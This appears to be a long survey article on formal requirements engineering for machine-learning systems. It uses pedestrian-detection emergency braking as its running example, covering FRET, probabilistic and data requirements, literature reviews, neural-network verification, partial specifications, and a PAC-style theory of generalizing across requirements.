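# Formal requirements for the safety, fairness and robustness of machine-learning systems

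## What is a requirement, and what changes when a component is learned?

Requirements engineering is the branch of software and systems engineering in which practitioners find out what people need from a planned system, write those needs down precisely enough to build and test against, and show that the finished system meets them. Researchers had blamed poor requirements for cost overruns and failed software since the 1970s, and by the 1990s the subject had its own conferences and journals. Part of the field deals with *formal requirements*, which are written in a notation with a defined mathematical meaning so that a program can check them.

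These methods were developed for software that people write line by line. Many systems now contain *learned components*, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small automatic braking system. A machine-learning model looks for pedestrians in camera images, and a controller with fixed logic applies the brakes when the model detects a pedestrian within a set distance.

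### The world and the machine

A vocabulary now common in the field comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic issues, such as what it means to refine a requirement. They published their mature answer in 1997 as *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*.

In their scheme a *requirement* (R) is a condition that stakeholders want to hold in the world once the system is in use. For the braking system, R might be that the car does not hit pedestrians, a sentence with no software in it. A *specification* (S) describes what the system itself must do so that the requirement holds: when a pedestrian appears within a certain distance, send a braking command within a fraction of a second. *Domain assumptions* (D) are statements about the environment that engineers take to be true whatever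 the system does, for instance that pedestrians are visible to the camera and that the brakes slow the car at a certain rate. The *satisfaction relation* ties the three together:

D, S ⊨ R

If the assumptions hold and the system meets its specification, the requirement holds.

An example shows how much depends on D. Suppose the detector reports pedestrians at 20 metres, the controller takes 0.3 seconds to respond, and the car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, it covers 3 metres before braking starts and 10 metres while braking, and stops 7 metres short of the pedestrian. On ice the brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, in which case it would need 28 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian even though the software met S.

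Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, requires that R be deducible from the assumptions and S with no further knowledge of the environment. An engineer who needs one more fact about tyres to finish the argument has to write it into D, where others can question it. Unquestioned assumptions do damage even when the reasoning is sound. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, describes a handbrake that releases when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver is pressing the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioner also raises the engine speed, so the handbrake releases when nobody wants to drive off. A similar assumption may have contributed to a serious incident with an Airbus A320 landing in the rain at Warsaw. The braking logic seems to have relied on the wheels turning whenever the aircraft moved along the runway, which is false when a plane aquaplanes.

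Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks that the specification is the right one. Jackson contrasts the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with fairly straightforward programming errors, with systems whose results are disastrous even though their hardware works and their software satisfies its specification. Verification can catch errors like the Therac-25's, but it can't catch a wrong specification.

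A specification may mention only what Jackson calls shared phenomena, which are events and states that involve both the machine and the world, such as a button press, a sensor reading or a motor command. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a floor request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This requirement is easy to formalise, but no software can satisfy it without new equipment in the lift, because ordinary buttons and floor sensors cannot distinguish one passenger from another.

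### One requirement at three levels of precision

Stakeholders usually first state requirements in plain English. *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, by Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues at the engine maker Rolls-Royce, lists eight faults of such requirements, including ambiguity, vagueness, untestability and omission, especially of what should happen when something goes wrong. To address these faults, the team proposes a small set of sentence templates. Any preconditions come first, then the trigger, the name of the system, the word "shall" and the response. "When" marks an event, "while" a state, "if … then" an unwanted situation and "where" an optional feature; a requirement that always applies has no keyword. The team used the templates to rewrite part of a certification document for aero engines, and the new text was free of five of the eight faults. However, one rewritten sentence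 still forbids "unacceptable thrust or power oscillations", and no template can determine how much oscillation is acceptable.

FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, takes the idea further. Users type in a restricted English called FRETish. As Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, describe, a parser splits each sentence into fields (the mode in which it applies, the condition, the component, the timing, the response). The tool then fetches a matching formula from a store of templates and fills in the names. The formula is in *temporal logic*, ordinary logic with added operators for time. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "now or at some later moment", and F≤2 means "within two time steps". A rule for the braking controller could take these forms:

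| Form | The rule | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Free English | The car should brake promptly if there is a pedestrian close ahead. | Little beyond spelling and a list of suspect words such as "promptly" |
| EARS | When a pedestrian is close ahead, the braking controller shall apply the brakes. | That the sentence has a trigger, a named system and a response |
| FRETish | `whenever pedestrian_close BrakingController shall within 2 ticks satisfy brakes_applied` | That every field is well formed, so that a translation into logic exists |
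| Temporal logic | G (pedestrian_close → F≤2 brakes_applied) | Whether a recorded run obeys the rule, whether a model of the controller can ever break it, and whether it clashes with other rules |

Once the rule is written as a formula, a FRET user can draw a sequence of signals and see at which moments the rule holds. Other tools can search a model of the controller for a run that breaks the rule. FRET can also test *realisability*, which means checking whether any component could meet all the requirements, whatever inputs it receives.

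Translation requires decisions that people can skip in English. In FRETish, "when" and "upon" refer to the moment at which a condition becomes true, and "whenever" refers to every moment at which it is true. If the rule had begun with "upon", a controller could comply by tapping the brake once and letting go while the pedestrian was still in the road.

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, faced many such decisions when they translated 146 English requirements for a robot that helps people to dress. Some sentences contained several obligations, and others, written for different hazards, were equivalent, which left 117 distinct FRETish requirements. "Timely" became "within 5 ticks" in one place and "within 30 seconds" in another. A demand that the robot detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least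 0.9. The numbers came from an expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory, and the team spent about ten hours with that expert clarifying the wording. Somebody had to choose the 0.9, because FRET required a number but did not supply one. The English wording had hidden the validation question of whether a robot that may miss one potential collision in ten is safe enough.

### When nobody writes the specification

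The variable `pedestrian_close` in the table is a signal inside the car. The controller only has to react to this signal, so engineers can write the controller's specification in full. The detector has to produce the signal from the pixels of an image, which are all it shares with the world. A specification in Jackson's sense would be a condition on pixel values that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Developers collect labelled images instead of writing this condition, and a training algorithm derives the detector's behaviour from the examples.

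The examples introduce unstated assumptions. Bennaceur and colleagues used a driving simulator to vary the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly for some children, who look small in the image, for some people crossing from left to right, and in some bad weather. The system behaved as if D said that pedestrians are adult-sized and come from the right, although no engineer had written that.

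Developers limit this problem partly by declaring an *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions, such as road type and weather, in which they intend the system to work. In the satisfaction relation, the ODD is the part of D that sets these limits. It also helps to sort failures. If a detector misses a child in conditions the ODD covers, the failure counts against the system, whereas a miss in extreme fog may only show that the developers did not define the limits clearly. But an ODD does not state how often each condition occurs. Two towns can both fit "urban roads, daylight, dry", yet the same detector can make more errors in the one with three schools on its main street.

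Developers state and test the behaviour of learned components as rates. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) for a pedestrian emergency brake, requires the recognition component to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and to miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. The 93% came from a worked example in AMLAS, a published method for assuring machine-learning components, and the developers then tested whether their system could reach it. Although the figure is good evidence of what the detector can do, it is weak evidence that 93% accuracy is enough to protect pedestrians.

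An error rate also doesn't specify how the errors are distributed. A detector that misses 7% of images at random will miss five in a row less than twice in a million tries, but one with the same overall rate can miss every image of one person in a dark coat. The SMIRK requirements address this with a separate rule that, in 99% of sequences of five images, the component must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) contains a comparable rule that an object must receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. A looser version accepts the proper class in four frames out of five. The paper's motivating case is the 2018 accident in Tempe, in which an Uber vehicle's sensors detected the pedestrian but its perception system failed to classify the pedestrian consistently.

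Formal notations were slow to accommodate percentages. Van Lamsweerde remarked that requirements of the form "in at least X% of the cases" had little support. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added a probability field to FRET, partly because learned components call for one. With a probability above 0.99, the braking rule becomes

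P≥1 [ G (pedestrian_close → P>0.99 [ F≤2 brakes_applied ]) ]

where P>0.99 [ … ] means that what stands in the brackets happens with a probability above 0.99. The position of the number is important. If it governed the whole sentence, a car that never braked could pass, provided that pedestrians were rare enough. Mavridou and colleagues therefore attach the probability to the response alone. Tools can check such a formula against a model of the system as a set of states with a probability for each step between them. For a learned component those probabilities have to come from test data, so the result is only as good as the match between the test data and the road.

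### Requirements for data

If examples serve as a specification, then presumably the examples should be specified too. Vogelsang and Borg (2019) made this case early, in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*. They interviewed four data scientists for about an hour each. Two worked in research and two in industry, one on cars and the other on credit risk. Vogelsang and Borg suggest that *data requirements* may form a new class of requirement, covering the collection, format, range, quantity and quality of training data.

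The interviews contain good reasons for it. One data scientist described training data from a client whose staff had entered figures to suit the firm's incentive system. The model looked fine in development but was useless in operation. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the project had relied on a false domain assumption, that the records reflected reality. Another data scientist pointed out that a model can learn nothing about a disease from a single case. Vogelsang and Borg conclude from this that a requirement on data quantity should concern the diversity of the examples, not their number.

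The interviewees also cared about the choice of measure. One regarded predictive power as a functional requirement, on a par with what ordinary software must do, and complained that customers do not understand the measures. If 10% of the records in a dataset contain errors, a program that never reports an error is 90% accurate. Similarly, if 93% of the images in a set show an empty road, a detector that never reports a pedestrian is 93% accurate on that set. Any accuracy target therefore has to be combined with a limit on missed pedestrians.

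Four interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and the study included no requirements engineers. The most experienced interviewee, who told the story about the incentive system, doubted that one can place requirements on the data at all: "You could try, but it won't help." On that view, data scientists can only make the best of the data they have. This objection is much stronger when a team inherits old records than when a carmaker decides which streets to film, at what hours and in what weather.

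Vogelsang and Borg also distinguish the performance a team can check right after training from performance in operation, which it can only specify as a goal. Because real data may drift from the training data after deployment, they want validation to continue for as long as the system runs and the requirements engineer to specify when and how often to retrain the model.

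## How much research is there, and how much of it is formal?

Research on requirements for AI systems is young, and very little of it uses a formal notation. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) is a *systematic mapping study*, a review that sorts a field's papers into categories. It found 126 papers published by July 2023. The earliest two were from 2017, and 35 were from 2022.

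### What the 126 papers cover

The team searched two digital libraries and two search engines for titles that combine "requirement" or "requirements" with a term such as "AI" or "machine learning". This produced 1,790 records, or 795 without duplicates. Three team members screened these and kept 93 papers whose main subject was requirements engineering for AI. They then followed the references and citations of those papers, repeating the process until they found nothing new, which added another 33.

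Of the 126 papers, 104 deal with analysing requirements, 87 with eliciting them from stakeholders, 77 with specifying them and 53 with validating them. These figures overlap because a paper can cover several activities. Seventy-four papers propose a solution. Academics alone wrote 88 of the papers, company staff alone wrote 11, and the two groups wrote 27 together.

These counts show what researchers write about, but not how well any of it works. A paper about how hard it is to specify a detector counts towards the 77 just as much as a paper that specifies one. Only 30 of the 77 introduce a new way to specify requirements, and three apply an existing one. The review also shows signs of haste, so small differences between the categories mean little. The team measured agreement between its readers on just 20 judgements about five papers, and it reports 28 workshop papers as 33.3% of the total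 when they are 22%.

Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues did not count formal notations, but a rough count is possible from their tables of existing and new practices, which list one formal specification language, Alloy, and one paper that uses it. In that paper, Ries, Guelfi and Jahić (2021) specify a dataset of images of digits. Engineers draw the dataset's structure as a diagram, a tool translates the diagram into Alloy, and a solver looks for examples that satisfy all the constraints. If two requirements contradict each other, no example exists, and the engineers learn of the conflict before they train anything. The formal requirement covers only the data and places no condition on what the trained network does with a new image.

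A more generous count adds five papers. One presents a textual language for requirements on datasets and neural networks, one expresses data requirements as properties, one examines which kinds of specification suit learned components, and two propose testable requirements for machine vision. That makes six papers out of 126, or about 5%, though the true figure could be somewhat higher because the tables describe each paper in only a line or two. The common methods are much less formal. Sixteen papers use interviews, and eight use goal modelling, in which analysts diagram how a system's functions serve its stakeholders' aims.

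### Earlier and later counts

Other reviews report very different totals. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues list three earlier reviews. Villamizar and colleagues found 35 studies up to December 2020, Yoshioka and colleagues found 32 up to August 2021, and the smallest review found 27 up to mid-2020. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022) extended the smallest review by a year and reached 43 studies, 13 of which contained no evaluation. Relevant studies were hard to find, and in one library eight of the first ten search results were about using AI to manage requirements, not about requirements for AI.

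The number of papers in a review depends on its scope as much as its date. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning: A Review and Reflection* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) covers 163 papers up to June 2022, more than the later mapping study, because it includes work on explainability, data pipelines, physics-based models and applications. Only nine of the 163 concern elicitation and specification. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Breda, Valle and colleagues) searched in December 2025 for papers on specification alone and kept 23. Nineteen of these propose or extend an approach, and only two supply a tool.

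Three of the reviews describe notations in enough detail for a comparison:

| Review | Search up to | Papers | Formal notations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | mid-2021 | 43 | Signal Temporal Logic (1), Traffic Sequence Charts (1), Alloy (1) |
| Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues | July 2023 | 126 | Alloy (1), five borderline cases |
| Breda and colleagues | December 2025 | 23 | Alloy (1), three borderline cases |

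The same Alloy paper appears in every row. Signal Temporal Logic extends temporal logic to continuous measurements such as speed and distance. Tuncali and colleagues used it to write requirements for a self-driving car's perception system and tested them in a simulator. Their paper is missing from the collection of 126, even though that collection is almost three times the size of Ahmad and colleagues' and covers two more years. Traffic Sequence Charts show traffic situations as a series of snapshots. The study that used them describes a prototype for finding contradictions between requirements, which could not find them all.

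More recent work shows little sign of change. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) still cites the mapping studies of 126 and 43 papers as overviews of the field, and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) calls requirements engineering the least studied phase of development. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) examines how well EARS and two other requirements formats, all structured English with no underlying formal logic, capture the contents of model cards and datasheets, the documents in which developers describe their models and datasets.

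### The formal-methods literature

Researchers in formal methods have built up a separate literature on machine learning. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025, selected from 916 search results. Their count leaves out part of the field because they searched only four digital libraries, excluded preprints, and required each paper to mention formal methods or formal verification explicitly. Other reviews cover safety requirements and the monitoring of running systems.

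Newcomb and Ochoa sort the studies into eight families of methods. Three families, with 27 studies between them, mostly work out what a trained network can output over a bounded set of inputs. One technique passes intervals through the network layer by layer. Suppose that an input x lies between 0 and 1, that two neurons each output x, and that the network outputs the difference between them, which is always 0. Simple interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. That range proves that the output stays below 2 but not that it stays below 0.5, which is also true, so the tool returns "unknown" for the second property. Other techniques turn the network and the property into constraints for a solver, which searches for an input that breaks the property. They can give exact answers but don't scale well to large networks.

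Nine more studies use model checking, which explores the states of a simplified model of the system, and seven monitor systems while they run. The remaining three restrict a system's actions to safe ones or estimate the risk of a violation.

Many of the 46 studies verify robustness, which usually means that small changes to an input do not change the output. Others verify that a collision-avoidance controller commands only safe accelerations, that a prediction moves in one direction as an input rises, or that a chatbot conversation follows a set protocol. None verify fairness, because the review covers only safety.

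The review's table of applications mostly lists types of model. Eleven studies concern neural-network controllers, five reinforcement-learning policies (trained by trial and reward), and five perception. The studies that address a concrete use are often about aviation or driving. The only chatbot study uses an older design that extracts structured data from each message, and Newcomb and Ochoa list large language models as a gap in the research.

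There is little evidence from real use. The studies verify small or medium-sized networks, and many test their methods only on small benchmarks. Cofer and colleagues (2022) did flight-test a collision-avoidance network, but their proofs cover the software around it, which checks each flight plan and switches to a safe backup when necessary, so they did not have to prove the network itself correct. Only seven of the 46 studies discuss their limitations explicitly, and another six do so in part.

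### Two communities, two vocabularies

It seems, from these counts, that one community elicits requirements without formalising them, while another verifies properties with no elicitation step. Consistent with this, the list of 126 papers and the list of 46 have no paper in common. This is partly because Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues searched for titles containing "requirement", which none of the 46 titles does. Formal-methods researchers write about "properties", "robustness" and "verification" instead. Any of the 46 could still have entered the 126 through citations, but none did.

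In terms of the satisfaction relation, the first community works mainly on R and on the data, and the second checks whether a component meets some S. Few papers in either list argue that this S, together with the domain assumptions, is enough to guarantee R. Without that argument, a proof that small changes in pixel values don't affect a network's output is little evidence that the car will stop.

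The division between the two kinds of work is a strong tendency with a few exceptions, most of them recent. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, Bachiri and colleagues (2025) turn an English description of how an automated vehicle should behave into driving scenarios, derive logical properties from the scenarios and verify a neural network against them. Tao and colleagues (2025) provide templates for users to state requirements for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and then check a model of that system. Kirov and colleagues (2023) formalise and verify the safety requirements of a network that predicts the condition of aircraft equipment. All three seem to begin with requirements that somebody has already chosen. Chakraborty and colleagues began at an earlier stage, clarifying the wording of the dressing robot's requirements with an expert as they formalised it. Hu and colleagues, in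 the two machine-vision papers among the borderline cases, base their requirements on what people can see.

### What automotive engineers do

Interviews with practitioners help explain the gap. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. They recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and their own contacts, so the sample is not random.

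Ninety per cent of the participants talked about breaking requirements down into smaller ones. One described starting from a limit of one collision in a billion hours and dividing it among the parts of the system. Breaking requirements down becomes much harder at the learned component. Another participant could estimate how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely people had to label the training images, because that depends on how the software uses the labels. A third participant rejected the classical top-down process for self-driving cars: "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements."

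Redundancy can make a required miss rate easier to meet, because each detector can be allowed to miss more often when several algorithms and sensors look for the same pedestrian. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. If heavy rain blinds both at once, the joint rate can be far higher, and checking each detector against its own requirement will not reveal this.

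In practice, the engineers rely on scenarios and operational design domains. Some begin with rough requirements and refine their idea of correct behaviour as they test the car in simulation or on the road. The design domain also guides data collection. If a model does badly at night or in snow, the team gathers more examples from those conditions.

Habibullah and colleagues report no formal notation in their findings. This is weak evidence by itself, because they asked about documentation, safety and quality in general. But Breda and colleagues describe a similar result from a later interview study by Saeeda and colleagues (2025), which found that automotive companies that develop perception systems together rely on natural language, design domains and statistical performance measures.

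The participants also struggled with questions that an engineer would have to settle before choosing a notation or writing a formula. One asked whether recognising 99% of objects is enough. Another wondered how to tell whether a dataset covers enough variety of children, and whether to group them by their size in the image or by the conditions around them.

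## Can anyone specify a concept such as "pedestrian"?

The usual answer is no, at least not completely. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), an early study of machine learning under the car industry's main functional-safety standard, suggests that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". Engineers train a detector, the argument goes, because they cannot describe what a pedestrian looks like precisely enough to program a rule.

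Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories and that examples have to supply the rest. ISO 26262 assumes that developers specify a component's safety requirements completely and verify each design step against them. Salay and Czarnecki calculate that without a specification, developers lose about half of the standard's verification and testing methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each.

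The argument proves less than it seems to, because a specification defines success without providing a way to achieve it. A proof checker defines exactly what counts as a valid proof, yet developers still train models to find proofs, so a complete specification does not always make learning unnecessary. Even when a complete specification is unavailable, a partial one may still be possible.

### Avoiding the concept

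Some safety requirements can avoid the concept of a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers use machine learning only for what they cannot acceptably program. Detecting all pedestrians within 10 metres requires learning, but radar, laser ranging and ordinary signal processing can detect obstacles within 10 metres without it. An obstacle detector also catches every pedestrian, which is enough for a car that brakes for anything in its way. But if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it must also identify which one is a person.

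Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, specifies the whole car instead of the detector. For an emergency brake the formula is

G (dist(ego vehicle, env object) > Δ)

which means that the distance between the car and an object around it always stays above a minimum Δ. Nobody has to define a pedestrian to write this. Engineers can then search a simulation for detector errors that make the car break the rule. In one such search some misclassifications turned out to be harmless, while another was a real hazard.

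This formula is close to R in the satisfaction relation, so the team building the detector still has no S. The search also covers only the pedestrians that the simulator can draw, so what pedestrians look like is now a question about D.

### Rules for part of the concept

Salay and Czarnecki define a *partial specification* as a constraint, in a formal language, that every input–output pair of a component must satisfy. For a component F it can take this form:

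for every input I: if I satisfies *pre*, then (I, F(I)) satisfies *post*

A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, whereas a partial one may allow several.

For a detector that answers yes or no, the constraint can be a necessary or a sufficient condition. Salay and Czarnecki's necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, so the detector must not answer yes for anything taller. Their sufficient condition is a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, so the detector must answer yes for any such figure. A person in a wheelchair satisfies the first condition but not the second, so a detector that misses this person violates neither constraint.

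Salay and Czarnecki also say that both conditions hold only with high likelihood, and they mention elsewhere that a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin. A tool that treated the sufficient condition as exact would report an error whenever the detector correctly ignored such a mannequin.

Another kind of constraint is an *invariant*, a change g to the input that must not change the output: F(g(I)) = F(I) for every I. One example is shifting the image one pixel to the right. This is too strong if it applies to every image. If blank pixels fill the gap on the left, enough shifts turn any image blank, so a detector that always satisfied the constraint would have to give all images the same output. The constraint needs a precondition, for instance that the pedestrian stays inside the picture, and checking that precondition requires a pedestrian detector.

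Salay and Czarnecki call a similar circularity the *grounding problem*. Their sufficient condition is easy to write in logic with the predicates Leg, Arm, Torso and Head, but no program can evaluate Leg on an array of pixels without a definition of a leg. They suggest a notation closer to images, such as a jointed model of the body that a program can fit to the pixels, though developers still train such models partly from examples.

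Partial specifications are still useful. Developers can use them to check a dataset, guide training, test the trained model and catch faulty outputs in operation. A single constraint covers infinitely many images. But meeting these specifications doesn't prove that a model is good, since a detector that always answers "no" satisfies every necessary condition.

*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) proposes specifying the domain concepts behind a word like "pedestrian" and using them as a benchmark to reveal gaps in the dataset and the model. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) indicates what a list of these concepts might include: the pedestrian's pose, extent, movement and activity, as well as lighting, occlusion, clothing and the density of pedestrian traffic. Someone who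 compared the training data with this list might have anticipated the failures that Bennaceur and colleagues found in their braking system, but only if the list had divided "extent" into adult and child sizes and "movement" into directions.

Lists also grow quickly when features combine. Eight features with four values each give 65,536 combinations, too many for most datasets to cover well. Rahimi hopes for a "universally accepted" benchmark, but a list that everyone accepts can still omit wheelchairs because nobody thought of them.

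### People as the standard

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use human decisions as the standard instead of defining the concept. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it must not affect the model's either. Most robustness checks consider only changes that people can hardly notice, but this rule also covers frost, blur and glare that people notice but that do not change their decisions.

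The rule has two formal versions, and both apply within the range of changes that people tolerate. *Correctness preservation* requires the model to be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals. *Prediction preservation* requires the model to keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the change is minimal. The second version needs no correct labels, so engineers can use it on unlabelled images.

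To find the range, the team built a score for how much a change degrades an image, using two existing measures of perceived image quality. A score of 0 means no visible loss, and values near 1 mean severe loss. They did not simply count altered pixels, because brightening a dark picture can make objects easier to see. They chose eight types of change using a checklist of computer-vision hazards. About 2,000 online participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and answered "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 answers for the main image collection. The limit for each type of change is the score at which people's performance drops significantly. For accuracy, the limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for colour jitter.

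Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Failing is only weak evidence that a model's accuracy dropped, because the test requires strong evidence that it did not. A model whose accuracy did not change at all would pass only about one time in 20. Under added noise, the accuracy of the widely used ResNet50 fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, but the standard deviation of that difference was larger than the difference itself, so there may have been no real drop. Other drops are hard to attribute to chance. With altered contrast, for example, the accuracy of a classifier for small, low-resolution images fell from 99.4% to 91.3%.

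The requirement compares the model only with itself. In one of the paper's illustrations, ResNet50 satisfies correctness preservation although it labels only a third of the images correctly, both before and after they are brightened or darkened. Engineers therefore also need an accuracy target, which they must derive from the hazard. The limits also depend on the images. The limit for frost was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on the low-resolution set, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with its own cameras, and with pedestrians instead of cars. A human standard can also be too low, because people overlook pedestrians in dark clothes at night and a car with infrared or laser sensors should do better.

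### Consistency between frames and between labels

An engineer who cannot say what a pedestrian is can still say that pedestrians do not jump across the street in a twenty-fifth of a second. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* introduces a language for such rules, *Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic* (STPL), which combines temporal logic with operations on regions of an image. One of its shorter formulas is

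□ ∀Id. [∃] □ˢ₍₀,₃₎ σ(Id)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every frame of the recording (the same operator as G) |
| ∀Id. | for every object with an identifier in that frame, |
| σ(Id) | take the region inside the object's bounding box, |
| □ˢ₍₀,₃₎ | keep only the points that lie in this region in the current frame and in each of the next three, |
| [∃] | and check that at least one point is left. |

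Each object's boxes must overlap across four successive frames. The paper contains data for six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. Object 1, a car, passes because its box hardly moves. Object 3, a pedestrian, fails immediately because its box spans pixel columns 522 to 632 in the first frame and 877 to 972 in the second. The identifier has moved from one person to another. A program can find this error without knowing the right answer for any frame. In the third frame, object 2's label changes from cyclist to pedestrian, which breaks the rule that an object must keep its class.

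But "every object" here means every object the system has detected. A pedestrian the detector misses has no identifier and so cannot violate the formula, and a lamp post that the detector labels a pedestrian in every frame also satisfies it. Read literally, the formula also seems to fail whenever somebody walks out of the picture, since an absent object has no region. Checking formulas in the full STPL language is also PSPACE-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known, although the paper identifies a part of the language that tools can check efficiently.

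Other rules concern the labels within one frame. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, argue that developers should write such rules down first and use them at every stage, from data collection to testing. Their main example is ROAD-R, a set of 22 driving videos with 41 possible labels and 243 requirements in propositional logic, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once and that it cannot move. Six leading video models, trained in the ordinary way, violated at least one requirement in at least 89% of their predictions, whatever the confidence threshold. One model correctly labelled a traffic light as red, then labelled it as both red and green in the next frame. The 89% figure includes trivial and serious violations alike, so it does not show how many were dangerous.

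High accuracy does not guarantee consistency. Giunchiglia and colleagues also predicted people's risk of diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk can't fall as the period gets longer, but the neural networks' predictions broke this rule for over 99% of patients. Random forests, a simpler method, broke it for about 20%. Of the four methods, random forests had the fewest violations but also the lowest accuracy at five years.

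Developers can build a logical requirement into a model by adding a penalty for violations to the loss that training minimises, which makes violations rarer, or by designing the model so that violations are impossible. For example, suppose a model returns every label that scores above 0.5 but must never return both "red" and "green". If "red" scores 0.7 and "green" scores 0.6, a final step that caps the green score at one minus the red score lowers it to 0.3, and the model returns only "red".

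If the light is actually green, the output is now consistent but wrong. The contradiction would at least have signalled an error to the car's other software. Guaranteeing consistency removes that signal without removing the error, so it seems wise to record how often the final step has to change the output.

### The dataset as the specification

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) includes "data as requirements" among the ways to specify a learned driving component. This approach is attractive because labelled images need no definition of a leg and so avoid the grounding problem.

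Salay and Czarnecki reject the idea of using the training data as a specification. A dataset is finite, nobody can guarantee that it represents all the inputs the car will meet, and the most dangerous situations are often the rarest. Training cannot also serve as verification, because it fits the model to the same examples.

Datasets also inherit the inconsistencies of the people who label them. Some vehicles in the data behind ROAD-R are labeled "incoming" and "outgoing" at the same time, and the STPL tool found mismatched labels in KITTI. A solver can detect contradictory formal requirements, but training on contradictory labels raises no error and produces a model that compromises between them.

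Careful labellers can also produce inconsistent labels. The woman whom the Uber vehicle killed in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across the road. In a dataset with separate labels for pedestrians and cyclists, one labeller may call such a person a pedestrian and another a cyclist, and the dataset then specifies both. The remedy is a written instruction to labellers, for instance that anyone on foot counts as a pedestrian. That instruction is a partial specification, so even a dataset that serves as the specification depends on written rules. Salay and Czarnecki therefore ask for both the strongest partial specification that developers can write and a set of requirements for the data. Developers can use the rules to find bad labels, and examples such as the person in the wheelchair to find where a rule is too narrow.

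### From known requirements to unseen ones

A team that follows this advice ends up with many requirements, each covering part of the concept. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) ask when a model that meets the requirements used in training will also meet new ones. The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning deals with success on new examples of a fixed task. Their framework, *Aligned-PAC learning*, extends it by treating the requirements, as well as the examples, as a sample.

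Each requirement, or *proxy*, is a triple (ℓ, 𝒟, τ). The loss function ℓ scores the model's errors, 𝒟 is a distribution of examples (not the domain assumptions D), and τ is the highest acceptable average loss. One proxy might be that the detector misses no more than 7% of children who cross at dusk. The proxies come from a distribution 𝒯, and the aim is to find a model h that minimises

Pr₍ℓ,𝒟,τ₎∼𝒯 [ Eₓ∼𝒟 ℓ(h, x) > τ ]

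This is the probability that h violates a requirement drawn at random from 𝒯. Once a model meets a requirement's threshold, improving further on that requirement does not lower this probability, so excellent results on adults in daylight cannot make up for failing to detect children.

The strongest results concern testing a finished model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the *mis-alignment gap* as the model's average violation over all of 𝒯 minus its average violation on the training requirements, where a violation is the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds τ. They prove that a tester can estimate the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of fresh requirements and examples proportional to log(1/δ)/ε². In the worst case, no method can improve on this number by more than a constant factor.

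A simpler test accepts a model only if it passes every requirement in a fresh set. By the test's formula, with 120 requirements and 35 examples for each, a model has at most a 5% chance of passing if it exceeds the threshold by more than 10 percentage points on over 5% of all requirements. Ten points is a wide margin when the limit is a 7% miss rate. With a margin of one point, the tester needs 3,466 examples for each requirement, or about 416,000 in total.

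These guarantees hold if losses lie between 0 and 1, if the tester draws the new requirements independently from 𝒯, and if the developers finalize the model beforehand. If they repair the model after seeing the results, they generally need new requirements for the next test.

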